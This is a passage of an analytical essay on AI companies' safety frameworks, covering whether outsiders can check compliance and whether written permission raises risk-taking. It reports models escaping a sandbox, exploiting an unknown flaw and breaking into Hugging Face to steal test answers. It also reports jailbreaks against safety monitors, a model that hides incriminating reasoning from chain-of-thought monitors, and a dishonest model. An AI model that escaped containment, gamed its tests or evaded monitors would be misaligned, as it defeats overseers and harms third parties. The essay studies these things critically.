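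Such a report would be unusually candid. But outside the cases that depend on competitors, Anthropic would not have to stop, whatever the report found, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In the earlier example of a developer with no rule and a 47% chance of survival, publishing an honest report would make that chance public but would not change it.

A report lowers the risk only if somebody reacts to it, or if having to write it makes the company more careful. There is some evidence of the second effect. After Anthropic published a report on its level 3 safeguards, Karnofsky often heard colleagues who were considering a change point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. It is less certain that outsiders will react. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, liked the transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly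 without any single moment setting off an alarm. The move from "very low" to "low" in August was one such small step. It may have been entirely justified, but a series of these steps could lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the commitment. Late in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. He said that the delay wasn't a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would review it in January and extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress. So a developer can slow down without a rule requiring it. But Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is satisfied, and if it speeds up too soon, nobody will be able to show that it broke a promise.

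## Whether outsiders can check a rule and show that it was broken

Supporters of explicit rules say that outsiders can catch a developer breaking one. To do this, an outsider has to answer four questions.

1. Did the model cross the threshold?
2. Were the safeguards good enough?
3. Did the company do everything else the rule required, such as running tests or pausing?
4. Did the company change the rule first?

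Anyone who keeps old copies of a rule can see whether it has changed. The company holds most of the evidence on the other three questions. Critics have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of breaking their own rules, and both companies had published enough for people to argue about the details.

### Anthropic's level 3 safeguards

Anthropic first used its level 3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed them, but the company thought its next models might. Anthropic turned the protections on before establishing that Opus 4 needed them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company's policy let it deploy a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed".

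Nobody, including Anthropic, could say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The evidence was still inconclusive nine months later, when Karnofsky wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

This uncertainty didn't make the rule much harder to check, because Anthropic had treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. An outsider only had to check whether the safeguards met the level 3 standard. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem when a company decides that a model is below a threshold, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7, because outsiders then have to trust the company's tests. Anthropic has since said that confidently ruling out one threshold for its newer models is increasingly difficult and requires assessments "more subjective than we would like".

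Whether the safeguards were good enough depended on what the standard required. Level 3 security was supposed to protect the weights against most thieves, but not all. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves the standard could exclude. The table compares the earlier text with Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| Possible thief | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
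|---|---|---|
| Employee without access to the systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with that access, acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Insider working for a foreign state, but not highly sophisticated | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated insider working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic calls this a minor revision. Critics were less sure, because outsiders didn't know whether a handful of employees or a large part of the technical staff had access to those systems. People also argued later about whether the excluded "insiders" included staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

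Anthropic's employees had disagreed about the same point. Karnofsky thinks the looser reading didn't require certain laborious measures, including limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. With these limits, a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as the weights. An auditor could have found that the limits worked perfectly and still not known whether the company had met its standard.

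As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy. The version quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* requires board approval, advance publication and an entry in a change log. The footnote is in the log, so the clear answer to the fourth question is that Anthropic did change the rule first.

Outsiders can't tell why Anthropic changed the footnote. It may have noticed that the old version committed it to more than it had ever intended, which would fit Karnofsky's view that stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available. Or it may have realized that it was about to fail its own standard. A company probably reads its rule most closely just before the rule applies, so we would expect a late edit in either case. A notice period would make such edits less suspicious. If changes had taken effect 60 days after publication, Anthropic would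 have had to release Opus 4 under the old footnote or wait until July.

If Anthropic hadn't published its security standard, critics couldn't have accused it of lowering that standard. They could still have asked how well it guarded the weights against its own staff, but they wouldn't have learned that it made no promise to stop the most dangerous insiders.

Another accusation at the time shows how easily outsiders can get the details wrong. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a level 3 model without keeping a 2023 promise to define level 4 first. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete added a clarification to its article and answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would give early notice of the next level.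 Anthropic's web page of changes didn't highlight this change, but a marked-up PDF linked from it did discuss it. At least one person who had repeated the accusation withdrew it and apologized.

The written record let people correct the accusation, but they had to compare versions of a long document. Volunteers and journalists do most of this work, and they may not notice a change until after the release.

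### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch it treated as "High" in cyber capability. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in this category if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then add several protections. One applies to large-scale use inside the company and is meant to guard against a misaligned model, which could use its hacking ability to disable the systems that contain and monitor it.

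OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. In its full safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support the formal case its framework requires. It then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined "High" cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

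The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore of violating a new California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said that the model had completed the full testing process, and that experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

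The framework's text partly supports OpenAI. Its table lists the risks of each capability in one column and the required safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risks column, as part of the reason to worry about a model that is good at hacking. But the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy.

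Elsewhere, the framework already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and "High" capability in any category. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add very little. Well before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, interpreted the framework the same way as the critics. It noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

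The critics seem to have the better reading, because outsiders can only hold a company to what it wrote, though OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant.

OpenAI's reading also makes compliance depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Its report contains evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular tested it on.

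OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy with much confidence either, but it decided that the lack of a clear demonstration was enough reason not to require the extra safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been mandatory on either reading.

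The complaint has had no publicly known result. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan mentioned no ruling when she returned to the dispute in July. OpenAI had a weaker case than Anthropic for saying it changed its rule first, because Anthropic published its new wording before the release. OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the same report that announced the model, and promised to clarify the framework later.

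Critics could make this accusation only because the framework set a requirement they could compare OpenAI's monitoring with. Without it, they might have argued only that OpenAI should monitor its models more closely. They also depended on OpenAI's candour about the monitoring. If the safety report had left out that paragraph, the breach might have been much harder to find.

### A leaky filter doesn't prove a breach

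OpenAI had also built safeguards against outsiders misusing GPT-5.3-Codex, including an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Outsiders can test such a monitor quite thoroughly, and several did.

OpenAI reports that hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting forbidden answers to many kinds of requests. They found 6 that worked on every request in a test set and 14 that worked on most of them. Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for individual mistakes, and experts confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something and didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of the requests in a test set.

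OpenAI fixed or promised to fix the holes, but released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks remained hard to find, that it would still monitor the accounts of people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. The argument is reasonable because the monitor is only one of several layers, and some of the tests used earlier models.

But these results couldn't show that OpenAI had broken its rule. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The framework sets no threshold for failure, such as a number of jailbreaks or the hours needed to find one. By contrast, Karnofsky's example rule requires that determined users *reliably fail* to get the dangerous advice, and a jailbreak that works 78% of the time would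 be strong evidence that the rule had been broken.

### After the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had much better evidence of what the models could do. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models escaped from a locked-down test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

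Several experts thought this showed "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

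Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached this level. But he acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough, for example if the first definition requires taking deep control of a computer's operating system. People could also argue about whether the attack was new, or whether Hugging Face was well defended. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about this and promised a technical report.

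The attack also meant that OpenAI could hardly use its earlier defence again. It had said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in July reportedly worked on their own for days. They were different models, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" capability in another model, Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this assessment preliminary and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing a new version of its framework.

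People would have condemned the attack whether or not OpenAI had a framework. The framework also let them ask whether the company should already have stopped developing those models. Outsiders knew an unusual amount about what the models had done, but the answer still depended on a few words the framework did not define.

### A rule with a number in it

xAI's framework had a much clearer limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the case in a review for the Midas Project. In August 2025 xAI said that it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

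Anyone who knew the limit and the model's score of 71.9% could see the problem without access to xAI's records. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. Without the rule, the score would have been embarrassing, but xAI could have ignored it.

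A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. This complied with the rule, but a score so close to the limit raises the question of whether xAI trained or selected the model to pass this test. A precise number makes a rule easy to check, but it also gives the company an exact target.

Google's rule was vaguer. In its framework, the company promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher took this as a sign that the Deep Think update had been running on a new model.

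Outsiders could easily see the jump in the score, and it's hard to argue that it wasn't material. They couldn't see the additional evaluations or confirm which model was running, so they could make a good case that Google owed them a new evaluation, but not that it had failed to do one.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

A company can also comply with its rule by using a clause that permits weaker safeguards. Older escape clauses were for emergencies, but the newer marginal-risk clauses apply whenever a competitor's models already create much of the same danger.

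*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., October 2025) examines the frameworks of twelve companies and Shanghai AI Lab. It finds that at least six companies consider competitors' models when they assess their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The six clauses vary widely. Microsoft and Amazon merely compare their models with what is already available, which might include a competitor's model. Under Meta's framework, a model counts as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Google DeepMind may relax security if a model's abilities are similar to those of publicly available models with weaker security.

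OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

To use such a clause properly, a company needs to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out. Companies struggle to assess their own models, and a competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret, for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. A company may therefore underestimate a competitor's safeguards, especially if it would like to spend less on its own.

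Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and each stops 99% of dangerous requests. Both have a clause like OpenAI's, so each must stay more protective than the other. But some safeguards, such as investigations of suspicious accounts, are invisible from outside, so each company always underestimates the other by four percentage points. (All these numbers are invented.)

- A tests B's model and concludes that B stops only 95%. It announces that it will lower its own figure to 96%, which it believes is still better than B's.
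- B tests A's model and concludes that A now stops 92%. It announces a reduction to 93%.
- A now thinks B stops 89% and goes down to 90%.
- B now thinks A stops 86% and goes down to 87%.

If each company received 1,000 dangerous requests, 20 of the 2,000 would have got through at the start, and 230 would get through now. At every step, the company loosening its safeguards sincerely believed that it was the safer of the two and that anyone it turned away could get help from the other. Each could show its evidence and say that it had followed its rule. If the companies could have measured each other's safeguards accurately, neither would have had grounds to loosen its own.

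Anthropic's clause at the time didn't require it to stay safer than the competitor, only to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. With a clause like that, one careless company could start the decline even without any measurement error, because every other company could lower its standards to match.

The excuse that someone else is already creating the danger is often wrong. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch models, or may get more help from two models together than from either alone. Accidents are likely to increase with the number of people using unsafe models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes could be nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures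 by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

A duty to announce each reduction in safeguards does help outsiders. In the example, anyone could see both companies' safeguards getting weaker and object to the whole trend. If a company secretly lowered its safeguards and was caught, critics could show that it had broken its rule. Two companies with no written rules could make the same reductions without telling anyone.

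### How often companies comply

We can't tell from these disputes how often companies keep their promises. Gallagher's review covers OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and sorts their conduct into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them, but it gives no scores. The Midas Project was looking for violations, and is also a party to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its cases are useful evidence that the rules can fail, but a rate of compliance can't be calculated from a list of suspected failures. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

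A better study would sort every promise in a framework, including the dull ones, into those the company kept, those it broke, and those that outsiders couldn't check. The size of the last group would be especially informative, since a company might appear to have kept nearly all its promises only because nobody could see whether it had broken them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors two months later. These commitments go much further than OpenAI's 2025 framework, under which the company would bring in outside testers if it decided a release warranted them, and only "when available and feasible".

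In May 2025, someone inside Anthropic could have counted the people with access to the systems that process the weights and told the public whether the change to the footnote was minor. Someone inside OpenAI could now check the company's claim, made in a November 2026 post, that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A single unmonitored deployment would disprove the claim. According to the post, though, OpenAI still decides whether a model is safe enough to move to the next stage, with oversight from its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

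The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the disputed standard applied, so access wouldn't have settled it. OpenAI had already admitted that its monitoring fell short of that standard. An evaluator could have helped only if the company had agreed in advance to accept their reading of the rule. Gallagher notes that no independent body resolves such disputes before a model is released. She also warns that auditing does little good if the company has written a rule that is easy to meet, and points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

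Evaluators might help most by preventing mistakes about competitors. In the example of the two companies, an evaluator working inside both would have known from the start that each stopped 99% of dangerous requests. But it would need permission to tell each company about the other's safeguards, which companies prefer to keep secret.

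## Whether written permission makes people take more risk

Critics of explicit rules say that official permission makes people less careful, while supporters say that the conditions attached to it make them more careful. A deployment rule could have both effects, because it permits a release only if safeguards are in place. Much of the evidence comes from other fields, and the people in those studies rarely faced this kind of conditional permission.

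### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late, while the other four continued without a fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explaining why.

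The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the study's data.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high afterwards. The apparent further rise at the end is weak evidence of a real increase, because the middle column includes the first weeks of the fine, when lateness was still climbing.

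Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. To use invented numbers, suppose a father values a late pickup at 15 shekels but thinks it carries a 1% chance that the centre will expel his child, which would cost him 2,000. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. When the fine is introduced, he concludes that 10 shekels is the worst the centre will do, so he comes late. After the fine is abolished, he still doesn't fear expulsion, so he keeps coming late.

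The other explanation is about social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

Under the first explanation, parents learned something about the manager, who could punish them. An AI company that writes its own rule doesn't learn from it how a government would react to a dangerous release, though it might learn a lot if the government then praised the rule. The second explanation could apply inside a company without government involvement. Staff who once saw a risky release as an imposition on the public might start to see it as something they had earned the right to do by building a filter.

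But the fine is a poor match for a deployment rule. It never forbade lateness, and it did nothing for the teacher, because the money went to the centre's owner. Safeguards are supposed to reduce the harm, so a closer equivalent would be a centre that allowed parents to be late only if they had hired a babysitter to wait with the child. More parents might come late, but fewer teachers would have to stay. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, so their result is mainly a warning about giving permission for little in return.

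The result may not be very general, either. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people recruited online and asked what they would do. In their initial results, people expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers didn't find the change in moral attitudes that the second explanation predicts. Parents' actual behaviour is better evidence than people's predictions of their own, but ten day-care centres are a small basis for a theory that more than 2,000 later papers have cited.

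### Earning the right to misbehave

People at a company that has published a careful safety policy might feel entitled to take more risks. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well become more willing to behave badly. In the original demonstration, people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a White applicant for another.

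In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested how well such results replicate. From 224 articles, they identified about 110 experiments that could run online and repeated about 20 of them, chosen at random. They used 2.5 times as many participants as the original studies and registered their methods and analyses in advance. Some experiments tested more than one effect, so there were 25 findings to compare.

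| Finding | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour led to worse behaviour (licensing) | 73% | 8% |
| Good behaviour led to more good behaviour (consistency) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Most of the original experiments were much too small. If the true effects were the size the replications found, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting one.

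*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason for the failures. It combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, separated the experiments in which other people could observe the participants from those in which nobody could, and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. The licensing effect was 0.51 standard deviations when people were observed and practically zero when they weren't. An effect of 0.51 would mean that the average person who had already behaved well went on to behave worse than about 70% of the comparison group.

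Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants may have felt unobserved. That could explain why the replications showed so little licensing. But experiments with and without observers probably differed in other ways too, and Rotella and colleagues describe their evidence as moderate.

Moral licensing may work through reputation, with people taking liberties when their good record protects them from criticism. AI companies make their big decisions in public, so a safety framework could protect them in the same way. Critics make a similar complaint about companies that answer every objection by saying they followed their policy.

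The participants in these experiments did something good and were then free to do as they liked, though, whereas a developer with a deployment rule has also told everyone what it must not do. The research therefore applies more to decisions that the rule doesn't cover. For example, a company with a famously strict rule on biological weapons might become careless about how its own staff use its models. I expect licensing would appear there before it appeared in the releases that everyone checks against the rule.

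Donnelly and colleagues mention earlier findings that people keep behaving well after a good deed that required sacrifice, but feel licensed to behave worse after an easy one. If so, a developer would take more risk after publishing a document than after spending a year on expensive security work. But those findings come from the same literature that mostly failed to replicate, so they deserve little weight.

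### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The closest parallel comes from the space shuttle programme. Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known for years that gas sometimes eroded these rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why the agency kept flying. Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that NASA's staff gradually came to treat the evidence of danger as normal, which she calls the "normalization of deviance". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, describes how this happened. (It isn't independent support for her theory, because Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.)

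1. The design didn't allow for any erosion, so the first case broke the specification. Engineers studied it, decided that the joint could tolerate the damage, and accepted the risk.
2. That decision set a precedent. When erosion happened again, engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted.
3. Each flight that returned safely with worse damage extended the range of damage that they considered normal.
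4. Before every launch, a formal Flight Readiness Review approved the decision to fly, and managers classed the erosion as an "acceptable risk". The classification then determined how much time and money the problem got.

In January 1985, after a launch in exceptionally cold weather, engineers found that hot gas had got past the first ring and reached the second. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But erosion was officially an acceptable risk, so the work had a low priority, and they still had no test data on the eve of Challenger's cold launch a year later.

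The reviews also affected how people felt about the risk. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA's staff were convinced they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. Critics of explicit deployment rules fear that AI developers will come to feel the same way.

NASA also had a written rule that forbade launches. In July 1985, after engineers found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had failed on an earlier flight and the second was eroded, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the next flights. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the manager of the booster project imposed these constraints and regularly waived them, including six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior managers who reviewed that flight didn't know about the constraint, the reason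 for it or any of the waivers. The Commission also heard that someone had written on the tracking document that the project manager could lift the constraint.

NASA therefore had a procedure that permitted flights and a rule that prohibited them, and the manager waived the rule every time. Critics can fairly say that formal approval made a known fault look acceptable. Supporters can reply that the manager would have found it much harder to waive the rule six times if he had needed someone else's approval and had to publish his reasons. Challenger is also a problem for people who would rather publish risk judgements than bind themselves to a rule, because NASA's engineers judged the erosion one flight at a time, and each judgement looked reasonable in light of the one before.

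The reviews didn't always fail. When NASA found a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, it stopped flying, sometimes for months. It handled faults badly when the danger was ambiguous, and those faults resemble the cases in Karnofsky's grey zone.

After Challenger, NASA introduced a safety measure that labeled a fault "in-family" if it fell within past experience, so that unfamiliar faults would get more attention. Foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle counted as in-family, so it got less attention. In 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which then broke up on its way home.

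Both cases come from NASA, and investigators studied them closely because they ended in disaster. The same reviews must have accepted many other risks that never hurt anyone. We also can't observe NASA without formal reviews, so we don't know whether it would have taken more risk or less.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from Challenger and other disasters to AI. It warns about "symbolic compliance", in which managing risk becomes a ritual that people perform for its own sake. In one example, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, and fatal crashes followed. Such examples make symbolic compliance a plausible danger in AI, but they don't show how common it is in AI companies.

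### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra is a useful test because the model reached the highest threshold in the company's written rules. The main steps took less than a month.

- On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability and paused some of its work on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.
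- On 18 August it said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By then it had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.
- On 28 August it restarted that run under new safety and security requirements.
- On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that its safeguards were good enough for release.
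- On 3 September it began the release. Most users got a version with restricted cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first, and then to more people doing defensive work.

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an account with no special privileges.

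OpenAI also had evidence that its safeguards were better. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

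The refusal figures allow a rough check for risk compensation. The share of forbidden requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of its earlier level. If each success with Astra were more than about five times as dangerous as one with Sol, that would cancel the improvement in this layer of protection. I know of no published estimate of that ratio. OpenAI also has other layers, including limits on who can use the advanced functions, so the total risk could have fallen even if the ratio were higher than five.

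One safeguard became weaker with Astra. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, says that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. This is probably a good reason to prefer Astra's behaviour, but the company also had to rely more on the model behaving well.

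### What OpenAI's framework required

The framework in force required a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at release. OpenAI did more than this in some ways. It began pausing work when it couldn't rule out Critical capability, although the framework required safeguards during development only once a model had reached the threshold. It also warned the public almost four weeks before the release.

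The framework gave much less guidance on what the safeguards should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, noted in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore worked out many of the details in August 2026, with a very capable model waiting for release, though a rule is supposed to settle such questions before there is a product to sell.

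It also left the company to decide whether it had done enough. Outsiders had two days between OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards and the release, and they didn't know how long they had. On 1 September the company wouldn't give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The original framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a more definite test because it scored the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI might have passed Astra under that test too, but it would have had to say that the remaining risk was medium or lower, whereas the later wording only required it to say that the safeguards were sufficient.

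A supporter of explicit rules would say that the threshold made OpenAI pause work, spend money and restrict some of Astra's most valuable functions. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new kind of monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the training runs it covered. A critic would say that the framework turned an alarming discovery into a routine step, so that OpenAI disclosed in a launch announcement that its model had reached the highest danger level the company had defined.

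The Hugging Face attack makes it even harder to tell what effect the rule had. It happened only weeks earlier, and a company with no framework might also have stopped to fix its security after its models broke into another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the attack and Astra's possible Critical capability as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI says the two-week training pause followed the attack and gave it time to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The framework is a more likely cause of the pause announced on 7 August, since OpenAI announced it together with its finding about the threshold, though here too we have only the company's account of its reasons.

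### When a developer holds back without being forced to

OpenAI later shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal alignment tests. If that model also reached the Critical threshold, the framework required strong protection against the model's own unauthorized actions, so poor results were a good reason not to release it. But the framework didn't clearly require OpenAI to shelve the model, because it set no minimum alignment score. OpenAI's leaders could have added more monitoring, declared the risk sufficiently minimized and released the model.

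The decision counts against the strongest version of the legitimation argument. If written permission reliably led companies to release whatever they could justify, OpenAI would have had an incentive to construct a justification here. The decision is weaker evidence against the claim that permission makes companies somewhat more willing to take risks on average. OpenAI may also have had reasons unrelated to the framework, such as the harm another incident would do to its business.

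In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, before it decided how to release Claude Mythos Preview. That promise therefore can't explain any caution the company showed with this model, or the six-week delay to new models that it announced late that year.

A defender of binding rules could answer that Anthropic had spent more than two years under its old policy and kept the habits and staff it had acquired after dropping the promise. The parents in Haifa who came late also kept their new habits after the fine ended. A sceptic could say that the old promise never had much effect. To decide between them, we would need to know how Anthropic would have behaved if it had never made the promise.

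### A comparison that could settle the question

The public record is compatible with at least three accounts of what OpenAI would have done with Astra without its framework. It might have released the same model with the same safeguards on the same day, in which case the framework made no difference. It might have released Astra in early August with weaker safeguards, in which case the framework helped. Or the test results might have alarmed staff so much that they would have waited until December, in which case the framework did harm by giving them a respectable way to proceed.

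Future cases would be more informative if companies recorded managers' intentions before testing a model against a threshold. Each responsible manager could write down when they would release the model and with which safeguards, and leave the answers with an outside evaluator. It would support the critics' view that written permission encourages risk if the plans became less cautious after a lawyer or a safety team confirmed that the policy permitted the release. Evidence against that view would be a policy stopping managers from releasing the model as early as they had planned. The weakness of this method is that managers who have worked under a policy for years can't easily imagine what they would want without it.

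An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers would recruit reviewers with relevant experience, such as security specialists and managers who approve risky products, and give them all the same evidence about imaginary AI models. Some models would have inadequate safeguards, and others would barely meet a reasonable standard. Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of three conditions.

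1. The reviewer decides whether to release the model, with no policy to follow.
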